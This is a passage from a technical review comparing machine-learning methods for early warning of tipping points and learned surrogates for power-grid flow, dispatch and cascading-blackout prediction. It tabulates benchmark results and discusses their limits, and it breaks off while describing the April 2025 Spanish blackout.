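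Sevinchan and colleagues report results for 15 systems, although the count in one of their charts is 14. The score below is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen record that leads to tipping above one that doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5. Each figure is an average over a group of systems.

| Test systems | Rising variance | Bury's classifier | TipPFN, no examples | TipPFN, two examples |
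|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 simulations like the training data | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| 5 more realistic simulations with a threshold | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| 4 simulations of rate-induced tipping | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| 3 datasets based on real records | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| All 15 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.86 |

These tests are hard because many of the simulated records that didn't tip came from systems that moved towards a threshold and stopped short. With two examples, TipPFN also did fairly well on rate-induced tipping, which wasn't in its training data. TabPFN, a general model for tabular data, received the same examples and averaged 0.67, so the examples explain only part of TipPFN's lead over the other methods.

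But the examples can include earlier tipping events in the same system, and a national grid operator or a researcher studying the Atlantic circulation may have none. For them, the relevant column is the one without examples, where TipPFN was no better than guessing on rate-induced tipping and only slightly better on the real datasets. In a simplified model of the Atlantic circulation, where only the speed of change separated the runs that tipped from those that didn't, it scored 0.26, meaning it usually ranked the safe runs as more dangerous. Where a good simulator exists, simulated examples may substitute for real ones. They worked about as well as real ones in an experiment on the extinction of water fleas.

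A method with a good score can still raise many false alarms. If its outputs for dangerous and safe records follow normal distributions with equal spread, a method that scores 0.86 can catch 78% of dangerous records while raising an alarm on 22% of safe ones. Half of the records used to calculate these scores were dangerous. If one in a hundred were dangerous, only about 3% of the alarms would be correct.

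### Running a learned model past the threshold

Instead of classifying records, a learned model can act as a simulator with a dial for the changing condition. *Reservoir computing* is one way to build such a model. A reservoir computer is a network of a few hundred units or more whose connections are random and never change. At each time step it updates its internal state:

new state = (1 − α) · old state + α · tanh(W · old state + V · x + w · (p + p₀))

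Here x is the latest reading from the system and p is the condition. W, V and w are fixed random connection strengths, and α and p₀ are settings. Training fits only a final linear step that turns the state into a prediction of the next reading. The user then feeds each prediction back in as the next x, sets p to any value, and watches what the simulated system does.

*Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* (Zhai, Grebogi and Lai, 2026) compares reservoir computers with Transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. A Transformer carries no internal state from step to step. In this experiment, it predicted the next reading from up to 512 earlier ones, with the condition supplied as an extra input.

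Their main example was a simulated food chain of a resource, its consumers and their predators. The condition K is the amount of the resource that the environment can support. For K below about 0.99976, the populations fluctuate chaotically and indefinitely. Above that value, they fluctuate for a while, and then the predators die out. Zhai and colleagues trained both kinds of model on three safe values of K and tested them at 1.0. They did the same with three other systems.

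| System | Condition | Training values | Threshold | Test value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food chain | Carrying capacity | 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.99976 | 1.0 |
| Small power system | Demand for reactive power | 2.98968, 2.98973, 2.98978 | 2.989826 | 2.989830 |
| Laser pulse in a cavity (Ikeda map) | Strength of the laser input | 0.91, 0.94, 0.97 | 1.0027 | 1.01 |
| Flame front (Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation) | A coefficient of the equation | 196, 197, 198 | 200.04 | 200.14 |

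Past the threshold, the voltage in the power system collapses, the laser pulse settles into a constant state, and the chaotic flame front turns into a regular travelling wave.

Both kinds of model forecast the chaotic fluctuations well for several cycles at the training values, although the reservoir computers were more accurate. No Transformer predicted a collapse at the test values. Their forecasts kept fluctuating as they had in the safe range, even in much longer runs. The reservoir computers reproduced the fluctuations and then the collapse in nearly all trials.

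A model might be able to predict a collapse but place the threshold too high, so Zhai and colleagues also raised the condition step by step to see whether each model would ever predict one. For each system, they trained 50 models of each kind and started each model from 20 different stretches of data, for a total of 1,000 runs per kind.

| System | Transformer runs that predicted collapse | Average value at which they did | Reservoir runs that predicted collapse | Average value at which they did |
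|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food chain | 38% | 1.150 | 100% | 0.99986 |
| Power system | 0.1% | 3.026 | 100% | 2.98983 |
| Ikeda map | 0% | None | 100% | 1.0073 |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky | 30% | 200.33 | 94% | 200.16 |

In the food chain, the Transformers that did predict a collapse overshot the threshold by 0.15, more than seven times the width of the training range. In the power system, only one run in 1,000 predicted a collapse, and it overshot by 360 times the width of the training range. Most Transformers also missed the flame front's collapse, but those that predicted it were off by only about 15% of the training range.

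Zhai and colleagues tried several remedies for the Transformers:

- They trained on many more safe values, 27 for the food chain, 21 for the power system and 31 for the Ikeda map. The Transformers still kept fluctuating past the threshold.
- They built smaller and larger versions, with between 0.67 million and 15 million parameters. None did better.
- They gave the Transformers the same offset p₀ that the reservoir computers use. The food chain's collapse rate fell from 38% to zero, and the power system's rose only to 2%.
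- They tried two large pretrained forecasting models, PANDA and Chronos-2, without further training. Neither foresaw the food chain's collapse, but neither could reproduce its long-run behaviour in the safe range either, so this was a weak test of foresight.

Zhai and colleagues suggest, as a heuristic explanation, that a reservoir computer itself evolves over time, so a small change in p can destroy its pattern of fluctuation just as a small change in K destroys the food chain's. A Transformer learns rules for continuing recent patterns and may use the condition only to adjust those rules slightly. The safe data are consistent with more than one continuation, so the reservoir computers' success depends on how well their design suits these systems.

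The comparison was not quite even. Zhai and colleagues tuned the reservoir computers separately for each system. For the three smaller systems, they used a single Transformer design, chosen from four for its accuracy in the safe range. However, the Transformers had at least a hundred times as much training data, and the researchers searched a wider range of values for a predicted collapse when testing them.

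### How far the result reaches

The experiment shows that a model can forecast well in the safe range and still miss the collapse just beyond it. It does not show that Transformers in general cannot foresee tipping, because TipPFN is also a Transformer. TipPFN learned from many simulations of systems approaching thresholds, while the Transformers in the collapse experiment learned from the safe behaviour of a single system.

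The reservoir computers' success would be harder to repeat on a real system, because their users knew which condition was changing and supplied its exact value. In the power system, the highest training value and the threshold differ by about one part in 65,000, a smaller difference than any operator can measure in a grid's demand from moment to moment. If the inputs omit the condition that matters, as with the unrecorded maintenance in the three-line example, the user cannot vary it to look for a tipping point.

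The thresholds were also close to the training data. In the food chain, the distance from the last training value to the threshold was half the width of the training range, so the results provide little evidence about a threshold ten times as far away. The equations had no random shocks, which all real ecosystems and grids have. The reservoir computers needed 1,000 to 10,000 readings at about 50 per cycle. For an animal population with a yearly cycle, collecting that many would take 20 to 200 years of weekly counts.

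The search also did not measure false alarms. It began just above each true threshold, so it could not show whether a model would predict collapse at safe values. This starting point may make the reservoir computers' estimates look somewhat more precise than they are, because no estimate could fall below the threshold.

A reservoir computer can correctly predict that the predators will die out if K stays at 1.0, but it can't reliably predict when. At the same value of K, different reservoir computers predicted the collapse at different times, and so did the same one when it started from different data.

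### Real records and false alarms

Sevinchan and colleagues tested the model TipPFN on the August 1996 blackout in western North America. They gave it about nine minutes of grid frequency data from before the failure and no examples from other events. Its estimate indicated instability two minutes before the failure became apparent. For a laboratory population of cyanobacteria under increasing light, the warning came about a week before the collapse.

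These results are encouraging but don't show how often TipPFN raises false alarms. It ran on six single records in this way. Five end in a known transition, and the sixth, from the Atlantic circulation, has no known outcome. Estimating how often the method would give a control room false alarms would require running it on months of ordinary grid frequency data.

One of the six warnings came too late. In the record of the end of "greenhouse Earth" about 34 million years ago, when polar ice caps formed, TipPFN's estimate crossed the alarm level only after the change. *Climate tipping as a noisy bifurcation* (2010) reports that critical slowing down gave an excellent prediction of the same transition in a 2008 study. But that study was done in hindsight, and its method could have benefited from the known date of the transition, which isn't available to a live forecast.

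All the methods did poorly when Sevinchan and colleagues tested them on noisy pressure readings from a laboratory combustion chamber that can break into violent oscillations. TipPFN scored 0.52 with or without two examples, and the best of the other methods, rising variance, scored 0.57. TipPFN improved when the researchers gave it four examples that all ended in oscillations. An operator could supply such examples only after letting the chamber fail several times.

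The flickering classifier detected flickering in three of five real records. Two were body temperatures of dormice about to hibernate, and the third was a sediment record of the end of the African Humid Period, when the Sahara and its surroundings dried out. It did not detect flickering in two other dormouse records. Babazadeh Maghsoodlo and colleagues describe these two results as missed flickering in one place and as evidence that the classifier avoids false positives in another. These descriptions contradict each other, and the first fits their suggestion that the training data needed more examples with similar gaps between temperature spikes.

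Thresholds are hard to find outside the laboratory. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) reports that most studies of ecological tipping rely on models, and that a large analysis of field data rarely detected threshold-like responses. If such responses are rare, even a good detector will give mostly false alarms. They may instead be common but hidden by poor data. *Tipping points and cascading transitions* points out that warning methods need long, unbroken, detailed records, while many climate records are short or have gaps.

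The evidence on the Atlantic circulation illustrates the difficulty. Several recent studies read historical observations as signs that it is approaching a tipping point. Lohmann gives reasons for doubt:

- In several climate models, the total flow of the circulation, which is the obvious quantity to monitor, shows no growing fluctuations before a simulated collapse.
- Researchers who searched a simulated collapse for places where variability rises found about as many places where it falls. Real records of sea temperature and salinity also show rises and falls close together, so an analyst who picks a region after looking at the data can find either.
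- Variance and correlation often disagree, although slowing down should raise both.
- Slowing down does not reveal what comes next. In one simple model, the currents can stop in one part of the northern Atlantic and continue in another, so a real signal might precede a partial change and not a full collapse.

Two nearly identical simulations can also show the same warning signs before one tips and the other doesn't. Lohmann recommends using realistic models to work out which measurements should change before a collapse, checking that the physics explains why, and only then looking for the change in observations. Early warning signals were attractive mainly because they seemed to work without a realistic model, and this approach requires one.

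### Estimating when a system will tip

Masuda's method estimates where the threshold lies as well as whether one is near. Near a bifurcation, variance should grow along a curve that shoots up to infinity at the threshold:

variance = a · (û − u)^(−γ) + b

The method fits this curve and a straight line to the variances measured so far. If the curve fits clearly better three times in a row, the method raises an alarm and gives û as the estimated threshold. Across several systems, each simulated 100 times, it detected 93% to 100% of approaching thresholds. It raised no alarm in 200 simulations without a threshold, but half of those were easy cases because their variance grew in a straight line, which the straight-line model fits well. Noise that grew faster might have set off a false alarm.

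The estimated locations were much less reliable. Suppose that a condition moves at a steady pace and takes 100 years to go from its starting value to the threshold. Masuda's results for one standard system then translate as follows:

| Simulated conditions | Estimates within 10 years of the true date | Standard deviation of the estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced data, independent shocks | 70% | 10 years |
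| Unevenly spaced data, independent shocks | 59% | 12 years |
| Unevenly spaced data, correlated shocks | 32% | 125 years |

The last standard deviation is so large because a few estimates were wildly wrong. Across the other systems, between 21% and 91% of estimates fell within the equivalent margin. Early alarms, which would be the most useful, tended to come with estimates that were too low.

The method is harder to use on real systems. Masuda did not apply it to real data because evidence that variance rises sharply in this way near actual tipping points is still limited. Predicting a calendar date also requires forecasting how fast the condition will change, and a run of shocks could tip the system before it reaches the threshold. An analyst can fit an assumed equation for the system to the record instead of measuring variance in a moving window, but Lohmann warns that this hides the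 large uncertainty about whether the equation and the assumed course of the change over time are right.

*Universal early warning signals of phase transitions in climate systems* notes that a prediction of tipping can be validated only after the event has happened. Even then, the date may remain unclear. *Early warning signals of the termination of the African Humid Period(s)* examines a shift to a drier climate in Africa about 379,000 years ago. A line fitted to the sediment record suggests that the climate tipped 378,400 years ago, while the last strong wet spell suggests 379,200. The climate began flickering between wet and dry more than a thousand years before the transition, and this flickering makes it hard to choose between the two dates, which are 800 years apart.

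## Testing models of the power grid on outages and loads they have not seen

Power engineers can check a model's predictions more easily than climate researchers can, because they know a grid's equations and can solve them for an outage that has never occurred. They can therefore compare a learned model with the correct answer for almost any combination of loads and failures.

### What grid operators calculate

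A *power flow* calculation starts from the power that generators supply and customers draw, and finds the voltage at every node of the network. The voltages then give the load on each line. In an alternating-current grid each voltage has a size and an angle, which measures the timing of its wave, so engineers write it as a complex number. At every node i,

pᵢ + j·qᵢ = vᵢ · (Σₖ Yᵢₖ vₖ)*

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the active and reactive power entering the network at node i, vᵢ is the voltage, j is the square root of −1, and the star reverses the sign of the imaginary part. The matrix Y depends on which lines are in service and on their electrical properties. No formula gives the voltages directly, so a program starts from a guess and improves it step by step, usually by the Newton–Raphson method.

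*Optimal power flow* also determines how much each generator should produce. The solution is the cheapest set of outputs, or dispatch, that satisfies the power flow equations and keeps every generator, voltage and line within its limits. Many studies use a simpler linear version, in which the flow on a line is proportional to the difference in voltage angle between its ends.

Suppose a city at B draws 90 megawatts. Power costs $20 per megawatt-hour from a station at A and $50 from one at B. Three identical lines join A to B, A to C, and C to B, and each can carry 50 megawatts. The route through C is twice as long as the direct one, so in the linear version it carries half as much. The direct line therefore carries two thirds of whatever A sends, which limits A to 75 megawatts. The cheapest dispatch is 75 megawatts from A and 15 from B, which costs $2,250 an hour.

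Operators also follow the *N-1 rule*, under which a grid must stay within its limits after the loss of any one element, such as a line or a generator. If any of the three lines fails, the remaining route must carry everything A sends. To keep that route within its limit, A can send only 50 megawatts, which raises the cost to $3,000 an hour.

Checking the rule takes many calculations. A standard test grid with 118 nodes has 186 lines, so 186 single-line outages and 17,205 pairs of outages are possible, and operators want answers for many possible loads. Surrogates are attractive because they are fast. *ML-OPF-Bench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that a conventional solver took 433 milliseconds to find an optimal power flow on this grid and 14 seconds on one with 300 nodes. An ordinary neural network took 11 milliseconds on the smaller grid and 18 on the larger, including a power flow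 calculation to complete its answer.

### How an outage changes the equations

Suppose that A is sending 75 megawatts when the line from A to C fails. The direct line carried ⅔ of the power from A before the failure and now carries all of it. A model fitted to records of the intact grid will have learned the factor of ⅔, so it predicts a load of 50 megawatts, exactly at the limit, when the true load is 75.

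This is a concept shift because the outage has changed entries of Y in the full equations, while the model's inputs, generation and demand, are still the same. The inputs usually change soon afterwards too, because operators cut A's output and raise B's, and the records may not include that dispatch either.

### Heavier loads and different limits

*ML-OPF-Bench* compares 13 learned methods for optimal power flow, most on both the linear and full versions of the problem and the rest on one or the other. The researchers trained the models on 10,000 solved cases from the 118-node grid, with loads that varied randomly with a standard deviation of about 12%. They then tested the models, without retraining, on loads with a standard deviation of 25%. In a harder test, they used a published scenario of increased power demand, which has much heavier loads and different limits on generators and lines.

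The errors below are average errors in generator output, as a percentage of average output. The last column shows how far the most overloaded line exceeded its limit, averaged over the test cases.

| Method | Usual loads | Wider variation | Increased demand | Worst overload, increased demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, linear version | 0.711% | 1.455% | 78.020% | 146% |
| Network with penalties, linear version | 0.364% | 0.791% | 66.399% | 212% |
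| The same network plus projection | 0.421% | 0.962% | 13.174% | 0% |
| Neural network, full version | 0.306% | 1.549% | 87.063% | 124% |
| Graph network, full version | 0.958% | 7.153% | No solution | No solution |
| Network plus feasibility recovery, full version | 0.000% | 0.000% | 0.000% | 0% |

Wider variation made the methods perform moderately worse. Across the methods and the measures of error, violations and cost, the median increase was about threefold in the linear version and twofold in the full one. Increased demand made almost every method useless. The graph network, a type of neural network that passes information along the lines of the grid, gave no usable answer in any test case because the power flow equations could not be solved with its settings.

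The failed dispatches appeared to be 20% to 72% cheaper than the true optimum. In the three-line example, sending all 90 megawatts from A would cost only $1,800 an hour, but it would put 60 megawatts on a line that can carry 50. An evaluator who looked only at cost could mistake such failures for improvements.

Only projection and feasibility recovery kept violations low. Both solve an optimization problem with the new limits after the model makes its prediction. Most of the other models receive only the loads, so they could not have accounted for the new limits. The test therefore doesn't show how much the heavier loads alone contributed to the violations.

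### Losing one or two lines

*ML-OPF-Bench* did not include outages. Jolotia and Pareek tested how power flow models trained on the intact grid handle them. On a 30-node grid, they removed the most heavily loaded line, then the two most heavily loaded lines together. The errors are in "per unit", meaning fractions of a fixed reference value.

| Model | Intact grid | One line lost | Two lines lost |
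|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 0.00006 | 0.0059 | 0.0155 |
| Graph network, given the new layout | 0.0005 | 0.0061 | 0.0157 |

The ordinary network's error rose about 100-fold when the grid lost one line and 260-fold when it lost two. The graph network's error rose 12-fold and 31-fold, but only because it was less accurate to begin with. After the outage the two networks were equally inaccurate, even though the graph network had received the correct layout. It had seen only one layout in training, and Xu and colleagues had found that networks extrapolate poorly when an input that never varied in training changes.

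Jolotia and Pareek propose a correction that needs no retraining. They first train the model to predict standardized outputs z, from which they have removed the average and the correlations seen on the intact grid. After an outage, a conventional solver works out a few hundred cases on the new layout. The mean m and covariance matrix S of those solutions then convert the model's output back into physical quantities:

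prediction = m + S^½ · z

With 400 solved cases, this cut the ordinary network's error after the double outage by a factor of 28, from 0.0155 to 0.00056. That is still about nine times the original network's error on the intact grid. Larger grids need more solved cases. On the 300-node grid, 800 cases reduced the overall error by a factor of only 1.4, and 4,000 cases reduced it by a factor of 6.

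Adapting the model to all 166 single outages tested on the 118-node grid took 24 seconds on 48 processor cores, compared with 534 seconds for retraining it on each one. The correction is useful if an operator needs thousands of answers for the same layout. An operator who needs only a few can solve those cases directly, and in a cascade the layout may change again before the first 400 solutions are ready. Jolotia and Pareek tested only outages that left the network connected and the equations solvable, so the results don't cover outages that split a grid.

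### Training on more layouts

Including many layouts in the training data does not always help. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Liu and colleagues trained eight models on 50 layouts of a 14-node grid. Six of them met the practical standard of physical consistency less often than when they had trained on a single layout. An ordinary neural network's rate, for example, fell from 20.5% to 6.5%. Five of those six models receive only the loads, so their inputs do not show which layout applies. The two models that pass information along the lines improved slightly, to 11.8% and 19.3%.

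These rates look even worse because the standard is lenient, allowing the typical power imbalance at a node to be twice the typical load. However, the models trained for the same number of rounds on one layout as on fifty, and longer training might have helped with the harder task.

*LUMINA* (Jin, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test, in which a model must find the optimal power flow on a grid left out of training entirely. The three grids have 30, 57 and 118 nodes. The table shows results for its most robust model, a graph network trained with penalties for physical violations. "Included" means the model trained on all three grids, and "left out" means it trained only on the other two.

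| Test grid | Squared error, included | Squared error, left out | Violations, included | Violations, left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 nodes | 0.001 | 0.547 | 0.025 | 0.239 |
| 57 nodes | 0.009 | 5.225 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 118 nodes | 0.024 | 2.837 | 0.012 | 0.907 |

On the 57-node grid, the squared error rose more than 500-fold, which makes a typical error about 24 times as large, but the violation score did not change. This may be partly because the score has a floor, since every penalized version of this model scored 0.018 on that grid. The error can also grow without more violations, because a dispatch can obey the laws of physics and still be far from the cheapest one.

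In a companion paper also titled *LUMINA*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) conclude that training on several grids makes a model transfer much better to new ones, but their tables give little support for this. Adding a second training grid reduced the error on an unseen grid in only one of six comparisons, and reduced violations in four. Two or three grids may be too few to learn from.

There is better evidence for a more modest benefit, which is that a model already trained on small grids needs less training on a new one. To reach the same level of violations as a model trained from scratch, it needed 49% less training on the 118-node grid and 84% less on a 500-node grid. An operator with a good simulator can therefore save computing time, but must still train the model on the new grid.

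### Penalizing physical violations

Accuracy and physical consistency can come apart as grids grow. When Jin and colleagues trained a model without penalties on grids of different sizes, its error was lower on 500 nodes than on 118, but its violation score was 22 times as high. They therefore also tried an *augmented Lagrangian*, which adds penalties to the training objective. In simplified form:

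loss = squared error + λ·r + (ρ/2)·r²

Here r is the amount by which the model's answer breaks a constraint, such as the balance of power at a node, and ρ is a fixed weight. During training, λ increases for constraints that the model keeps breaking.

The penalties reduced violations on unseen grids by a factor of 3 to 82, but they can also make the answers less accurate. When all three grids were in the training data, violations on the 118-node grid fell by a factor of 39, but the squared error doubled and the dispatch cost went from 0.2% above the optimum to 4.8% below it. A cost below the optimum means the dispatch still broke some constraint.

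Penalties did not help in the other two benchmarks. Five of the methods in *ML-OPF-Bench* use physical constraints in training, and under increased demand their violations were as large as the ordinary network's. The two penalized networks in *Beyond Accuracy* did about as well as similar networks without penalties. Penalties probably helped Jin and colleagues' models because those models receive the grid's layout and limits as inputs. A penalty trains a model to stay within the limits that applied during training, and a model that receives only loads has no information about whether those limits have changed.

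### Repairing the answers with a solver

Projection, the method that worked in the linear version, replaces the model's dispatch with the nearest one that satisfies all the current limits. If a model proposed 90 megawatts from A and none from B, projection would change that to 75 and 15. Under increased demand, the repaired dispatches had no violations and cost 3.8% more than the optimum, because the nearest safe dispatch is not always the cheapest. Each answer took about 7 milliseconds, compared with 420 for the reference solver in ordinary conditions. But projection guarantees safety only in the linear version, which ignores voltage limits.

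Feasibility recovery handles the full equations. It checks the model's answer and runs an optimal power flow solver if the answer breaks any limit. In the benchmark, the model's answer failed the check in every test case. The method's perfect accuracy on the 118-node grid therefore came from the solver, and at 564 milliseconds per case it was slower than the reference solver alone. On the 300-node grid it was much faster than the reference, at 1.6 seconds compared with 14, but the repair failed in 108 of 1,000 cases.

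A repair also has to cover every limit that matters. Two other methods in the benchmark adjusted their predictions and still failed when demand increased. One corrects only reactive power, and the other relies on a guess about which limits will bind that it learned from ordinary conditions.

Liu and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for power flow, in which a program accepts answers that pass a physical check and recalculates the rest with a solver. If the share of accepted answers is a, and the check itself takes almost no time, then

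average time = model time + (1 − a) × solver time

If a model takes 11 milliseconds and a solver takes 433, accepting 95% of the model's answers makes the system 13 times as fast as the solver alone. Accepting 20% makes it only 1.2 times as fast, and accepting none makes it slightly slower. During a breakdown, when operators need answers most urgently, the share of answers accepted is likely to fall towards zero. Operators should therefore have enough computing power to solve every case with the solver. The check also has to use the grid's current layout, or it will approve answers for the old one.

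### Using the solver alone

The case for replacing a power-flow solver with a learned surrogate depends on how slow the solver is. Donnot, Tazi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking CPU, GPU, and ML Power-Flow Solvers from 14 to 70,000 Buses*, compared seven conventional solvers that run on ordinary processors, two that run on graphics processors, and three learned models. The team works at RTE, the French transmission grid operator, and wrote one of the graphics-processor solvers.

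The seven conventional solvers differed in speed by a factor of several hundred to a thousand, so a learned model can look fast or slow depending on which one it is compared with. The fastest learned model was faster than the best conventional solver on a single processor core, but not when that solver used the whole processor. The learned models were graph networks that the team had not adapted to the largest grids, so other designs might do better. The comparison covers only power flow. Donnot and colleagues accept that learned models may offer real gains in optimal power flow, which takes more computation. Still, a buyer should ask which solver any claimed speed-up was measured against, including the 39-fold advantage on the 118-node grid in *ML-OPF-Bench*.

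Donnot and colleagues also compared accuracy on the 118-node grid, including cases close to the point where the equations have no solution. A single generator that supplies one customer through a line shows why such cases are hard. Let P be the customer's demand as a share of the most that the line can deliver. If the generator's voltage is 1, the line has no losses and the customer draws no reactive power, the customer's voltage is

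V = √((1 + √(1 − P²)) / 2)

The voltage falls from 1 to 0.97 as the load rises from zero to half its maximum. It is 0.85 at 90% of the maximum, 0.76 at 99%, and 0.71 at 100%, so the last 1% of load lowers the voltage more than the first 50%. At the maximum, two solutions merge and then disappear, as the equilibria do at a tipping point, so no solution exists for higher loads.

The table shows the average power imbalance, in per unit, that each method leaves. The learned model is GENCO, the most accurate one available, and its figures come from its developers' tests.

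| Condition | Conventional solver | GENCO |
|---|---|---|
| Intact grid | 0.0000011 | 0.0027 |
| One outage | 0.0000009 | 0.0045 |
| Two outages | 0.0000008 | 0.0058 |
| Close to unsolvable | 0.0072 | 0.22 |

GENCO's imbalance doubled with two outages, a far smaller rise than Jolotia and Pareek found. This may be because its training data included outages, but the paper contradicts itself about this. The main text describes the training and test conditions as matching, while a checklist at the end says that none of them matched. Near the limit of solvability, the imbalance was about 80 times as large as on the intact grid.

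The conventional solver's average in the last row comes almost entirely from three cases in which it found no solution. Without them, the average is 0.0000019. A solver that stops without an answer at least alerts the operator, although the cause may be a numerical problem rather than a real collapse. A surrogate returns a set of voltages even when no solution exists.

For power flow, an operator should start with a fast conventional solver and adopt a surrogate only if it is faster on the same hardware at an acceptable accuracy. For optimal power flow, Li and colleagues rule out direct use of a model that occasionally breaks physical limits, because such violations can trigger protection equipment and spread. They still see a role for such a model in ranking possible outages, so that a solver can examine the most dangerous first. However, the model may rank a dangerous outage so low that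 nobody examines it. The operator can estimate how often this happens by also solving a random sample of the outages that the model ranked as safe, and repeating the check whenever the grid's layout or limits change.

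## Predicting cascading blackouts

When Jolotia and Pareek removed one or two lines from a test grid, all the other lines stayed in service. In a cascade, other lines fail too, and operators need to know early whether it will stop on its own or black out a region. Large cascades are too rare to provide thousands of training examples, so researchers train models on simulated cascades.

### How researchers simulate a cascade

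The usual simulation is a loop:

1. Remove one or more lines from a model of the grid.
2. Recalculate the flow on every remaining line.
3. Disconnect lines whose flow exceeds their limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no line is overloaded.

In the example with the city at B, when the line from A to C fails, the direct line carries 75 megawatts, which exceeds its limit of 50, so the loop disconnects it too. That cuts A off, and the loop ends because no overloaded line remains. The city has lost 75 of its 90 megawatts.

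For step 2, many simulators use the linear version of the power flow equations. Engineers call it *DC power flow*, although it describes an alternating-current grid.

### Predicting how a cascade will end

*Foundation Models Meet Power Grid Topology for Cascade Prediction* (Biswas and Naeini, 2026) uses DC power flow to simulate 30,000 cascades on each of two standard test grids, one with 118 nodes and one with 300. Each cascade starts with two failed lines, and the simulator then disconnects one overloaded line per step. The paper sorts the cascades into four classes by the share of lines that have failed by the end: small (up to 10%), medium (10% to 30%), large (30% to 60%) and very large (over 60%).

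The model must predict a cascade's class from its first four steps. In one example, five lines had failed by then. The smaller grid has 186 lines, so a cascade at that stage could still end with fewer than 19 failures or more than 111.

The model combines a graph network with Meta's language model Llama 3, which receives the flows and some summary figures as text. A small additional network sets the weight of each between 20% and 80%.

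Biswas and Naeini report the weighted F1 score. For each class, precision is the share of the model's answers naming that class that are correct, and recall is the share of cascades in that class that the model identifies. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and the weighted score averages F1 over the classes in proportion to their size. The combined model scored 0.94 on the smaller grid and 0.92 on the larger one. A random forest, which averages many decision trees and knows nothing about the grid's layout, also scored 0.94 on the smaller grid, but only 0.79 on the larger.

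The model was weakest on small cascades on the smaller grid, but on the larger grid it was weakest on very large cascades, which matter most. It put about one in five of these into the wrong class after four steps, and one in ten after eight. Small differences between these scores mean little, because the class-by-class results after four steps can't all be right. On the smaller grid, precision is higher than recall in every class, which is impossible if each cascade gets exactly one label.

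A model can also predict which lines will fail. In *Physics-Informed Graph Neural Jump ODEs for Cascading Failure Prediction in Power Grids*, Sevak, Jadhav and Bui (2026) trained one on 20,000 cases from the 118-node grid, simulated with the full power flow equations. Separate parts of the model represent the gradual redistribution of power between failures and the jump when a line disconnects. A penalty during training discourages internal states in which power doesn't balance.

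The model ranked lines by their risk of failure with a score of 0.991, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores less than 0.02. It explained 95% of the variation in lost demand, compared with 86% without the penalty. Penalties brought no such gain in *ML-OPF-Bench* when the grid's limits changed, but here the training and test cases came from the same grid and followed the same rules.

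Those results are for predicting the final outcome in a single step. When the model instead predicted the cascade round by round, feeding its own predictions back in as inputs, it explained only 73% of the variation in lost demand, and its score for ranking lines fell to 0.887. No simulated cascade on this grid lasted more than two rounds, so errors had little time to accumulate. On a 24-node grid with cascades of up to five rounds, the share of variation explained fell less, from 71% to 65%, but the model was already less accurate there.

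Each prediction took about 5 milliseconds, which Sevak and colleagues report is 100 to 400 times faster than their simulator. The simulator therefore took only about half a second to two seconds per case, so on a grid of this size an operator could simulate the most worrying cases directly.

### Moving to another grid

Biswas and Naeini also trained models on the 118-node grid and tested them on the 300-node one. On the larger grid, 13,206 of the 30,000 cascades were in the "large" class, so a model that always predicted "large" would be right 44% of the time.

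| Model | F1, trained and tested on 118 nodes | F1, trained and tested on 300 nodes | Accuracy, trained on 118 and tested on 300 | The same after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined model | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Graph network alone | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Language model alone, given the layout | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Random forest | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Always the commonest class | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

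When trained on the larger grid, the combined model was right about 91% of the time, 47 points better than always predicting the most common class. The transferred model beat that baseline by 28 points, and calibration on 1,000 labelled cascades from the larger grid raised this to 39. The graph network alone beat it by only 12 points before calibration, although it had done well on each grid separately.

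Biswas and Naeini call the uncalibrated test "zero-shot", but training for some of the models, including the combined one, used unlabelled data from the larger grid. The calibration labels came from simulating the new grid. An operator who can simulate 1,000 cascades can usually simulate 30,000, so transfer mainly saves computing time.

That saving can be large. *Prediction and mitigation of nonlocal cascading failures using graph neural networks* (Jhun, Choi and colleagues, 2022) reports that doubling the size of a grid made the simulation take about ten times as long, and that a grid of 25,000 nodes would have taken more than a year. The paper's simulator was simpler still. A node's load was the number of the network's shortest routes that pass through it, and the node failed if rerouting pushed this number above a limit.

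Researchers trained a graph network on 10,000 artificial grids with 100 to 999 nodes to estimate how much each node contributes to cascades, then tested it on grids with up to 8,000 nodes. Its estimates became much less accurate as the grids grew, but its ranking of the nodes stayed about as accurate. An operator deciding which nodes to reinforce first needs only the ranking.

The ranking transferred better to some real grid layouts than to others. The scores below give the average size of the remaining cascades as a share of their original size, averaged over every possible number of reinforced nodes, so lower is better.

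| Grid | Random order | Model's ranking | Ranking from full simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| France | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| United Kingdom | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.28 |

On the British grid, the method barely beat a random order, though Jhun and colleagues describe it as effective on all three grids. They don't explain the weak result, so the operator of another grid could not tell in advance how well the method would work there.

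Even the good result for Spain applies only to cascades that spread by overload. Spain's April 2025 blackout spread in another way.

### The blackout of 28 April 2025

Power began swinging back and forth across the grid half an hour before the collapse, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarizes the report of ENTSO-E's expert panel. The swings lasted from 12:03 to 12:08 and returned from 12:19 to 12:22. Operators calmed them by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, but these measures also raised the voltage.

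From 12:32:00 the voltage climbed quickly while large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts. The plants were running at a *fixed power factor*, meaning the reactive power they absorbed was a fixed fraction of their output, whatever the voltage. If that fraction is 0.2, a typical value, cutting output by 500 megawatts removes 100 megavars of absorption, which raises the voltage further.

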